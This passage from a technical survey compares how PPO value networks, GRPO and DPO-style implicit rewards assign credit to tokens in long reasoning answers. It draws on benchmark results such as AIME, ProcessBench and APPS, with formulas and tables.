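The same ByteDance team extended the method in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), mainly by making λ depend on the length of the answer. For an answer of l tokens,

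$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This gives 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, then removed one component at a time. The score is the average over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem.

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without training the value network in advance | 11 |
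| VAPO without separate λ for the policy and value network | 33 |
| VAPO without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Complete VAPO | 60 |

VAPO has four other components, including extra training on correct answers, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. The value estimates were therefore the most important part of the fix. The full method scored 60 to 61 in all three runs.

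### Can a value network register a sudden mistake?

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, doubt that these repairs are enough, though their paper contains no experiments. They argue that early steps in a long answer change the predicted outcome so little that noise hides the change. They also argue that a value network may average over the sudden drop in value when a single error makes a chain of reasoning worthless, because neural networks tend to learn smooth functions.

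The first argument isn't true of every early step, since the dropped minus sign cut the chance of success by 0.65 with more than half the solution still to come. The smoothness argument is more convincing, because a correct line and the same line with one wrong sign look very similar.

The formula doesn't support their further suggestion that VAPO's advantages come close to the λ = 1 form in long answers. λ does approach 1 as the answer gets longer, but only fast enough to keep the advantage mainly covering the next 5 percent of the answer. In the first token's advantage, the weight of the final one-step error stays near e^-20, or two billionths. VAPO therefore depends on its value network in long answers even more than they suppose.

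Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested directly whether value networks follow such changes. At five stages of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO, they took 512 answers to mathematics problems and marked nine evenly spaced points in each. They sampled up to 128 continuations from every point to measure how the chance of success changed from one point to the next. The value network got the direction of the change right 50.34 percent of the time at the first stage and 45.91 percent at the last. In one answer, when the policy wrongly gave x = 0 as the only solution of an equation, the chance of success fell by 0.992, but the network's prediction rose by 0.036.

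Some of the measured changes are sampling noise, which pulls any network's score toward 50 percent. Still, a network that tracked large changes well should have scored higher than this.

Their remedy, Tracking-Value PPO, changes what the network outputs. If the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

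In the four-token example, the second token lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.2, so the odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.25. The token must therefore be six times as likely in continuations that fail as in those that succeed. An ordinary value network predicts each value separately. The new network outputs a number for each token, adds up the numbers so far, and applies the logistic function to the sum to get a value. It trains on the same final outcomes as an ordinary value network, without extra samples or labels for individual steps.

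The policies' average scores on seven mathematics tests rose from 34.6 to 41.6 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. But the evidence that better token credit caused these gains is weak. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and varied only the value network's design, the share of changes in the right direction rose from 50.7 to 52.7 percent. Among changes larger than their standard error, it rose from 51.1 to 53.9 percent.

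They also report that the signs of the advantages agreed with the sampled reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than under PPO. These tests used λ = 1, where the advantage is the final reward minus the predicted value. Any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 then gives a positive advantage to a correct answer and a negative one to a wrong answer. The ordinary network's output is not restricted to this range, so part of the gain may come from keeping predictions within it. The rest would reflect how often all the continuations from a point had the same outcome, not which token deserved the credit.

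Keeping predictions in range can't explain all of the policies' improvement, because an ordinary network with the same limits and loss function improved on PPO by less. The new network's values were also closer to the sampled values at every position tested on AIME problems. The network may estimate the level of the value better but still be poor at locating the step that changed it. Wang and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, so we don't know whether larger value networks have the same weakness.

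They also ran VAPO on their two main models, where it scored 32.0 percent on the smaller and 37.6 percent on the larger, no better than PPO. This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to. Their PPO already used λ = 1, so the final reward didn't fade. They also don't mention training the value network in advance for the VAPO runs, and removing that step had hurt performance most in the original experiments.

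### Learning values from preference data

A value network can also learn from preference data before reinforcement learning starts, and then stay fixed. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose this method, called DVPO, in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. Their network learns token-level values from the data normally used to train a reward model. It also takes a sample of the policy's other answers as input, to help it infer how that policy behaves. With models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, DVPO matched or beat standard methods on chat benchmarks while using 30 to 40 percent less GPU memory and 30 to 45 percent less training time.

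Huang and colleagues argue that nothing is lost by skipping the reward model. Without new human judgements during training, a value network that learns from a fixed reward model can't gain any information about preferences beyond what the original data contained. They prove that training with and without the reward model leads to nearly the same policy updates if both sets of values are close to the true ones, but value networks are often inaccurate.

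Their argument also leaves out what a value network learns from the policy. A finished answer may deserve the same score regardless of which policy wrote it, but the value of a partial answer depends on the policy that will finish it, because a stronger policy can recover from more mistakes. A frozen network could therefore become less accurate as the policy improves. The argument also doesn't apply in mathematics, where a program can score each new answer and so provide new information during training.

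Like PPO, DVPO uses a separate network to estimate token values, but it learns those values from answers collected in advance, as DPO does with its implicit reward.

### Costs, and the alternative of a group average

PPO with a learned reward model keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the value network for a 7-billion-parameter policy at 112 gigabytes, including its optimizer's data. That is 16 bytes per parameter, and at the same rate a 405-billion-parameter value network would need about 6.5 terabytes. A value network can be smaller than its policy, but a smaller one may represent the text less well. The value network also adds computation, because every answer passes through it once for the predictions and again for training.

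Many developers avoid these costs with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Li and colleagues call the most widely adopted algorithm of its kind for training reasoning models. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and every token of answer i gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. Every token of a correct answer gets +1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. When all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

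GRPO is close to PPO with λ = 1. Both subtract a baseline from the final reward, but PPO predicts a separate baseline for each position, while GRPO uses the group's average at every position. If the average in the four-token example is 0.5, GRPO gives all four tokens −0.5 before dividing by σ, while PPO gives them −0.5, −0.6, −0.2 and −0.2. Both methods push the policy in the same direction on average, apart from the effect of that division and a small distortion because each answer counts toward its own baseline. A good value network would reduce the noise in the updates, but a bad one can add to it.

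This helps explain why giving every token the same credit works as well as it does. The group average comes from the current policy's results, so it can't fall out of date or inherit a bias from a reward model. *VAPO* argues that value networks have more potential, but grants that the group average is an accurate and stable baseline when a reliable value network is hard to train. GRPO needs several answers per prompt, but this isn't always extra computation compared with using a value network. VAPO also samples several answers per prompt, 16 in its case, because this worked slightly better than using more prompts with one answer each.

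GRPO spreads the blame for an error, such as the dropped minus sign, over the whole answer, so the signal becomes more diluted as answers get longer. Whether a value network does better seems to depend on how well it is trained. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments at the 8,000-token limit, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 percent on AIME, GRPO 35.8 percent and VC-PPO 41.9 percent. Wang and colleagues found a similar order with their 8-billion-parameter model, where PPO averaged 37.5 percent, GRPO 38.5 percent and Tracking-Value PPO 45.9 percent.

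## How well does the implicit reward assign credit in long answers?

Value networks often misidentify the step that changed a solution's chance of success, so the implicit reward doesn't have to be very accurate to compete with them. We can test it the same way, by sampling continuations from points in an answer and comparing the changes in success rate with the log-ratios. We can also check whether the log-ratios identify a mistake whose position we already know. Zhang argues that both log-ratios and value networks are only proxies for credit until someone calibrates them against continuations or against the effect of swapping one step for another. Such tests are rare for log-ratios, and the most thorough one covers models only up to 8 billion parameters.

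### Process rewards from right-or-wrong labels

A process reward model scores the steps of an answer. Training one usually requires a label for every step, which takes a lot of human work or, if the labels come from sampled continuations, a lot of compute. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues proposed the implicit process reward model, which doesn't need step labels. It uses a log-ratio, like DPO, but learns from single answers marked right or wrong instead of pairs of answers.

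Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, give its loss for an answer with outcome o (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,o \log \sigma(S) - (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(S)\big), \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here π_φ is a language model used only as a reward model. The total S should be above zero for correct answers and below zero for wrong ones. After training, the sum over the first t tokens estimates the value at that point, and the sum over one step's tokens is the reward for that step.

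*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which uses this model during reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy generates answers and a program checks them. The results are used to update the implicit process reward model, whose log-ratios provide token rewards for the policy. Because these updates need only final outcomes, the reward model can be updated as the policy changes, which is hard to do with a model that needs new labels for every step.

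### How a correct total can hide wrong parts

This loss, like DPO's, depends only on the sum of the token rewards. Suppose a wrong solution has four steps, with the mistake in the third, and the reward model gives it a total of −2. The step rewards might be 0.5, 0.5, −2.5 and −0.5, with the largest penalty on the mistake, or −2, 0, 0.5 and −0.5, with the largest penalty on the first step. The loss is the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues call this a mismatch between training and use, because training constrains only the scores of finished answers, while reinforcement learning needs scores for partial ones. They suspect that the individual rewards then come to reflect formatting and other features that are common in correct answers but don't make them correct.

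Their remedy is the implicit prefix-value reward model, or IPVRM, where a prefix is whatever part of an answer already exists. It averages the log-ratios up to each position,

$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

and trains that average at every position to predict the final outcome:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPVRM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[ o \log \sigma\big(\bar v(t) - m\big) + (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v(t)+m)\big)\Big]$$

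Dividing by t stops the score from growing with length. The margin m, set to 5, pushes the scores of correct and wrong answers further apart.

As with PPO's value network, every position in a wrong answer gets the label 0, including those before the mistake, and the model learns how often similar openings succeed. IPVRM is therefore close to a value network whose predictions are log-ratios rather than the output of a separate layer.

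The match between training and use still isn't exact. For the credit of a single token, Gao and colleagues take the change in the running sum t·v̄(t), not the change in the average. A little algebra turns this into

$$t\,\bar v(t) - (t-1)\,\bar v(t-1) = \bar v(t) + (t-1)\big(\bar v(t) - \bar v(t-1)\big)$$

A token that leaves the prediction unchanged should get no credit, but here it gets v̄(t), so tokens in an answer that looks good from the start all receive positive credit, whatever they contribute. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is neither a change in probability nor an unbiased estimate of the eventual reward.

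### Finding the first mistake

ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2025) is a test made up of step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, which range from school exercises to olympiad questions. A model must identify the earliest wrong step in each solution or report that there isn't one. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with a mistake and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that approves every solution scores zero.

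Gao and colleagues trained several reward models on the policy's own answers, using one correct and one wrong answer to each problem. They scored a step by summing its tokens' log-ratios. These are the average F1 scores:

| Reward model | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit process reward | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
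| IPVRM | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| EndoRM | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |

Q-RM is a separate model that learns token values from pairs of answers. EndoRM takes token rewards directly from the fine-tuned model, without training it on outcomes. EndoRM found mistakes better than DPO did on the two smallest models, so training on right and wrong answers had given DPO's log-ratios very little useful information about individual steps.

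In the Qwen family, DPO's score rose from 27.8 at 0.6 billion parameters to 42.4 at 8 billion, and IPVRM's lead over it shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2. Step credit from ordinary log-ratios also improved with size in the Llama family, though by less. This is some evidence against the claim that the implicit reward becomes noisier as models grow, but only for models far smaller than the largest ones.

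Yuan and colleagues scored each step by summing the implicit reward from the start of the answer to the end of that step. Under this rule, DPO scored 23.2 on Qwen3-0.6B, the implicit process reward 23.8 and IPVRM 32.1. A running total detects mistakes poorly because earlier credit can mask them. If 30 good lines have built up a total of 3, a mistake worth −2 still leaves the total positive.

The models differed much less at choosing between finished answers. When each picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers to mathematics problems, the average accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B was 19.9 percent with DPO and 20.7 percent with IPVRM, although their F1 scores were more than 6 points apart. On Qwen3-8B the accuracies were 46.7 and 46.8 percent. A model's accuracy at ranking finished answers is therefore a weak indicator of how well it assigns credit within them, in practice as well as in the two-token example.

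But some of the implicit rewards' errors on ProcessBench may come from the unfamiliar format rather than from poor credit assignment. The training answers had steps tagged as assessing, advancing or verifying, and the ProcessBench solutions have no such tags. Implicit rewards are probably more sensitive to this change than explicit models. Testing on solutions in the training format would separate the two causes.

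Other differences between the methods seem less important. DPO's rewards scored about the same as the implicit process reward, although only the latter has a natural zero, which could help on a test that needs a cut-off. The margin in IPVRM's loss explains little, since the score on Qwen3-0.6B was still 37.0 without it. Giving early positions more weight in the loss raised the score from 39.1 to 40.1. Giving late positions more weight lowered it to 37.2 but made the model better at choosing finished answers.

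### Credit for a single token

Gao and colleagues also compared IPVRM's token credit with sampled continuations. They took solutions written by the 0.6-billion-parameter policy, cut them off at random points, and selected the five most likely next tokens at each cut. They then had the policy finish the solution once from each token. Across 2,500 continuations, the correlation between a token's credit and the outcome was 0.02, roughly one standard error from zero.

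A high correlation was never likely. About a third of this policy's answers on these problems are correct, so a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.47. If the choice of next token typically changes the chance of success by 5 percentage points, even perfect credit assignment would correlate only about 0.1 with single outcomes. But 2,500 continuations should have been enough to detect a correlation of 0.1, so either the credit assignment was far from perfect or the choice of token typically changed the chance of success by less than 5 points.

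The accumulated score of a prefix did better, ranking a successful continuation above a failed one 64 percent of the time. Part of this may come from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which also inflates the explained variance of value networks. IPVRM seems to estimate roughly how likely an answer is to succeed, but not to identify which token changed that likelihood. Gao and colleagues report no such test for plain DPO.

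### Using the credit in reinforcement learning

Even noisy credit could help a policy learn. Gao and colleagues trained policies with different signals and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Training signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final outcomes only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| GRPO plus DPO token rewards | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
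| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO plus IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL plus IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

DPO's token rewards and PRIME each helped on two models and hurt on the other two. IPVRM helped on all four, though by only 0.1 points on the last. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

DistRL, their own training method, uses log-ratios to adjust not only the tokens the policy wrote but also those it might have written. One pass through the policy and reward model gives a log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary, whereas a value network would need to process each alternative separately. DistRL considers only tokens with a probability of at least 10 percent, an average of 1.33 per position, which may be why it adds so little.

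Some of IPVRM's advantage comes from how the researchers updated it. On easy problems nearly all the policy's answers are correct, and a reward model that keeps training on them can learn to approve everything. On Llama-3.2-1B, plain online updates drove IPVRM's accuracy toward chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. The researchers fixed this by shifting the cut-off according to each problem's success rate and giving more weight to the rarer outcome. On Qwen3-0.6B, DistRL scored 14.7 with the older implicit process reward, 15.4 with IPVRM and 16.7 with the balancing added, so training on prefixes accounts for only 0.7 of the 2-point gain.

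### Changes in the most important tokens

Developers often compute token credit once and then reuse it, which makes sense only if the credit is stable. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary DPO on 2,000 examples and followed 200 examples through 15 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their implicit reward. Only 56 percent of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were also in the top fifth late in training. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by about 20 percent.

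They also report an overlap of 33.6 percent, but that figure comes from comparing the token weights learned in a separate run of their own method, Se-DPO, so it is not a second estimate for DPO.

Neither figure measures whether the credit is right. A ranking can stabilize with the wrong tokens on top, and rankings tend to stabilize regardless as the learning rate falls toward zero at the end of a run. Zhao and colleagues cite an observation by Q-RM's developers that DPO can assign large rewards to punctuation and line breaks, and they interpret this as noise from early training that later fades. Their data fit that interpretation, but would fit a stable preference for line breaks equally well.

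Their more informative finding is that, in the second half of training, a token's implicit reward varied more between checkpoints when the reference model was less certain what to write at that point, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Important choices in a long solution often fall at such points, so the implicit reward may be least stable for the tokens that matter most.

Se-DPO trains a tiny network that takes the size of a token's implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position, and outputs a weight for the token in the DPO loss. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, weights that kept changing during training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.8 to 50.6 percent, while weights frozen early in training reached only 41.2. But the average score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. In a related run, the model scored above 9 on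 writing but 3.9 on mathematics. These are all final scores, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether the weights locate mistakes. The weak mathematics result gives little reason to expect that they do so in long reasoning.

### When a likelihood ratio ranks actions correctly

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes from work on hindsight credit assignment a condition under which a ratio of probabilities provably ranks next tokens by their value. The condition is that the ratio is q₁(v | s)/q₀(v | s), where q₁(v | s) is the probability that the next token is v given that the policy's answer will succeed, and q₀(v | s) is the same probability given that it will fail. By Bayes' rule, as in Tracking-Value PPO, the log of this ratio is how much v changes the log-odds of success. The odds before v are the same for every candidate token, so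 a higher ratio always means a higher chance of success.

DPO divides by the reference model's probability instead of q₀. Bayes' rule covers that case too. If q₁ describes the reference model's successful answers, then

$$\log \frac{q_1(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)} = \log P(\text{success} \mid s, v) - \log P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

With a right-or-wrong reward and β = 0.1, the optimal DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by about 22,000. Unless the reference model very rarely succeeds, the optimal policy therefore behaves almost exactly like the reference model restricted to its correct answers, and the policy's log-ratios rank the tokens correctly.

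In the earlier example of the dropped minus sign, we can treat the whole line as one action. The chance of success after line 30 is 70 percent. We assume that the reference model writes line 31 correctly 97 percent of the time.

| Line 31 | Reference probability | Success afterwards | log(q₁/q₀) | log(q₁/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign | 0.97 | 72% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Dropped sign | 0.03 | 5% | −3.79 | −2.64 |

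The mistake stands out in both ratios, but its size differs between them. Even a correct ranking can distort training if the sizes are wrong. Raising the chance of success from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.41, even though the second increase makes ten times as many additional answers succeed.

None of this applies to a policy that has only learned to separate some preference pairs. The identity requires q₁ and q₀ to be the true success and failure distributions of one policy, so a reward isn't guaranteed to satisfy it just because it is a log-ratio.

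Nguyen and colleagues examined a different log-ratio that often fails this condition. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a hint, such as a critique or the correct answer, and training rewards the tokens that the hint makes more likely. They propose checking whether the scores are higher for correct answers, whether the hint was written about the answer being scored, and how the training loss uses the scores.

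When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, answered AIME 2025 problems, a correct answer had a higher average token score than a wrong one 50.5 percent of the time, which is about chance. Hints about other answers to the same problem didn't make the score reliable. Five ways of adding the scores to training produced policies with 24.2 to 33.9 percent accuracy, compared with 64.2 percent for training on outcomes alone. A separate model given the same inputs picked the better solution about 94 percent of the time, so the hints did contain useful information.

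In a biology test with Qwen3-8B, where the hint stated the correct answer, the score favoured correct answers 81 to 92 percent of the time and training raised accuracy by 27 to 28 points. But a hint that contains the answer makes the tokens stating that answer more likely, so the score could separate right from wrong answers without crediting any of the reasoning. The experiment also included no comparison with a policy trained on outcomes alone.

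Nguyen and colleagues argue that a score that can't separate correct answers from wrong ones can't be ranking tokens correctly either. This is slightly too strong, because a score could rank the options correctly at every position but use a different scale at each one, which would make its average meaningless. Testing whether a score separates correct answers from wrong ones is still a sensible, quick first check. DPO's implicit reward often passes because DPO trains directly on whole answers, but the ProcessBench results show that passing can guarantee little about how well the reward scores individual steps.

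Their third check, in a separate run, found that the 10 percent of tokens at which the model was most uncertain received 57 to 71 percent of all the credit and blame. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO's token rewards are least stable at such positions, so a method that treats large log-ratios as reliable may put most of its weight on noise.

### Feeding DPO's token rewards to PPO

Reinforced Token Optimization, from *DPO Meets PPO* by Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2025), first trains a model with DPO and then uses that model's token-level log-ratios as rewards for PPO. PPO therefore receives a reward at each token instead of only at the end of the answer.

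The best policy depends only on the total reward of each complete answer, so dividing a correct total badly among the tokens only makes learning less efficient. But if the totals are wrong, PPO will optimize the wrong thing, however well they are divided. The method therefore changes how PPO uses the implicit reward but does not make its credit more accurate.

Zhong and colleagues judged the method by the quality of the trained policies. Gao and colleagues tried a similar idea when they added DPO token rewards to GRPO, and the rewards did not consistently improve final accuracy. Their runs had no value network, though, so the results may not apply to PPO. A PPO value network that learns from DPO's token rewards also can't serve as an independent check on them.

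### Weighting the tokens

Other methods keep the DPO loss but give some tokens more influence. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate each token's importance from two contrasting models. In their best version they train one model with ordinary DPO and another with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. A token's weight in a chosen answer is

$$w_t = \exp\!\left(\log \frac{\pi^+(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^-(y_t \mid s_t)}\right)$$

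with the log-ratio restricted to the range from −0.5 to 1.5. The weights therefore run from 0.61 to 4.48. In rejected answers the sign flips, so the tokens that the swapped model prefers get the most weight.

On a safety dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave safe responses 74.4 percent of the time after DPO and 96.7 percent after TIS-DPO. With random weights the figure fell to 21 percent, so the estimated weights clearly carry information. But this evidence is indirect, because it comes from final scores. The only direct evidence about credit is a pair of coloured examples, in which safety-related words tend to get high weights, with some noise. Refusals are also an easy case, because a few recognisable words often settle whether a response is safe. An error such as a dropped minus sign is harder to identify because it looks like ordinary, harmless text.

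In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) penalize tokens in rejected answers whose probability, relative to the reference model, has risen much more than that of the other tokens in the same answer. The penalty grows during training. In their tests, the method scored 67.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 58.3 percent for DPO. When they flipped 20 percent of the labels, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped by 2.9 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for DPO. They also tested TIS-DPO, which raised the safety rate by 6.7 points over DPO, a much smaller gain than Liu and colleagues had found with older models.

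TLRS-DPO also lowers a measure that Ji and Wan call token risk, from 0.41 to 0.25 on GSM8K. This drop doesn't show that credit assignment improved, because the risk is computed from the same log-ratios that the loss penalizes and would fall even if the method penalized the wrong tokens. That could easily happen. In the rejected solution with the dropped sign, the 30 lines before the mistake are correct, and a good policy may rightly make them more likely. A direct test would count how often the penalized tokens are part of the mistake.

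### Training the log-ratios on explicit values

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Value Optimization*, supply the information that preference pairs lack. They estimate the value before and after each step of a solution, then train the policy so that the step's log-ratio matches the change:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \big[r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big]\right)^{2}$$

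This is the formula for the implicit reward of a step, but here it is a training target rather than a result of training. The values come from a tree search, which explores up to five next steps at a time and records how often each branch reaches the correct answer. Two solutions with the same total reward but different step values now have different targets, so the targets determine how credit is divided among the steps.

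After three rounds, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.6 to 80.6 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 85.4 to 90.7 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one. With DPO on solutions from the same kind of search, the smaller model reached 75.3 percent and the larger one fell to 82.7 percent. A version of the method with one target for the whole answer did better than DPO but worse than the version with a target for each step, which suggests that the step targets help.

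Direct Value Optimization's targets differ somewhat from those in DPO's theory. The search averages the rewards of its branches, whereas the value in the theory gives extra weight to the best continuations. For the dropped minus sign, the ordinary value falls by 0.65, which at β = 0.1 gives a target log-ratio of −6.5. The optimal policy has a log-ratio of −2.64. Direct Value Optimization would thus suppress the mistake far more strongly than is optimal under the penalised objective. This may do no harm in mathematics, but it makes the log-ratios harder to interpret.

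Zhang and colleagues give examples of correct and incorrect solutions in which their method assigns low scores to the faulty steps. They don't report how often this happens on new problems. Their main evidence is again final accuracy, even though there is more reason to expect better credit assignment from this method than from the others.

They did try a value network as the source of the targets. Tree search produced a more accurate policy than the value network did, but that result doesn't show whether a DPO model's log-ratios are better or worse than a value network's predictions. The closest comparison is on ProcessBench, where Q-RM beat DPO's log-ratios on three of the four models and essentially tied on the fourth. But Q-RM learns from pairs, whereas PPO trains its value network on its policy's latest answers.

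None of these studies compares DPO's log-ratios with a PPO value network on the same partial answers. One could grade both against sampled continuations, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for value networks. But a PPO value network predicts how the current policy will do, while an ideal DPO log-ratio with a small β reflects the reference model's chances. A fair test would therefore need continuations from both the current policy and the reference model at every point.

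## Do models trained with a value network outperform models trained with DPO?

If a value network assigns credit better than DPO does, PPO should produce better models, especially on tasks with long answers. Published comparisons have had mixed results. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that DPO outperformed PPO on Reddit summaries in the original DPO paper, with a win rate of about 61 percent to PPO's 57 percent, as judged by GPT-4. In two larger studies in 2024, PPO performed better.

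### PPO's lead in dialogue and programming

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) tested dialogue on 7-billion-parameter Llama models and programming on Code Llama models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. In dialogue, PPO's lead was small. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts from HH-RLHF and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large by chance about one time in five. Human judges favored PPO by 45 to 29.

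The differences were larger in programming. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. On APPS, a model gets five attempts at each problem. On CodeContests, it writes 1,000 programs, tries them on public tests and submits ten.

| Model and test | Fine-tuned only | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, APPS introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B, APPS introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
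| 34B, APPS introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B, APPS competition level | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| 34B, CodeContests | 15.2 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

Ordinary DPO, which used only programs from the dataset, solved no CodeContests problems at all and often wrote meaningless fragments.

Better credit assignment probably isn't the main reason for these gaps. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1, so the value network only supplied a baseline that reduced noise, and its predictions at later tokens didn't affect a token's credit.

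Their tests of PPO's components support the same conclusion. A basic version of PPO solved only 18.0 percent of the introductory problems at 34 billion parameters, far fewer than iterated DPO. Normalizing the advantages raised this to 38.1 percent, larger batches to 42.3, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4. All four versions had a value network, so its presence can't explain the 26-point gap between the lowest and highest scores, although larger batches may also have trained the network better.

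DPO also had less to learn from. PPO training went through the programming problems 16 times, and the model wrote new programs each time. On APPS, iterated DPO used five programs per problem, written by the starting model. If none of them passed the tests, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer.

### Can DPO favor answers outside its data?

Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO can end up favoring answers that its dataset never mentions. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

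$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The DPO loss is lowest whenever b is zero, even if the policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9. PPO can't arrive at that policy, because giving the third answer any probability would make the KL penalty infinite. They conclude that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO can't find every policy that minimizes it.

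The example depends on the reference model giving the third answer a probability of exactly zero, which ordinary language models never do. If that probability were instead one in a million, PPO with β = 0.1 could reach the same split between the first and third answers, but only if its reward model scored the third answer about 1.5 points above the first. DPO's implicit reward would contain the same error. The comparison between real models therefore depends on which method makes such errors more often.

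Experiments suggest that DPO handles answers unlike its training data worse than PPO does. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, both DPO and the explicit reward model overrated some answers outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such answers unlikely. Another experiment, with a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama model, replaced the fine-tuned reference model with the raw pretrained one, whose programs resembled the training pairs less. DPO's average score on the APPS programming benchmark fell from 12.8 to 0.24 percent, while PPO's fell only from 15.1 to 13.8 percent.

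This is an advantage for PPO, but it comes from sampling and scoring the policy's own answers, including answers to unlabeled prompts. Hu and colleagues add that some of these objections to DPO, such as its inability to learn from unlabeled prompts, don't apply to their own offline method, EXPO.

### The same starting model and the same labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods more evenly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with both methods on each of five preference datasets, then tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The two methods scored nearly the same in factual knowledge and instruction following.

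The average difference was statistically significant but small. Two PPO runs with the same settings on UltraFeedback scored 62.2 and 61.7, so a half-point gap on a single dataset is weak evidence that one method is better.

We would expect better credit assignment to produce gains in reasoning and coding, but Ivison and colleagues suggest a simpler cause for the gain in reasoning. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even without examples to copy. A method that gives every token the same credit could also teach that habit, since writing out the reasoning is a feature of the whole answer.

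After training on UltraFeedback, PPO's reasoning score was 1.1 points above DPO's. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one added 1.9 points, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53 to 58 percent. The average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, although the larger reward model was much better at picking the best of 16 answers.

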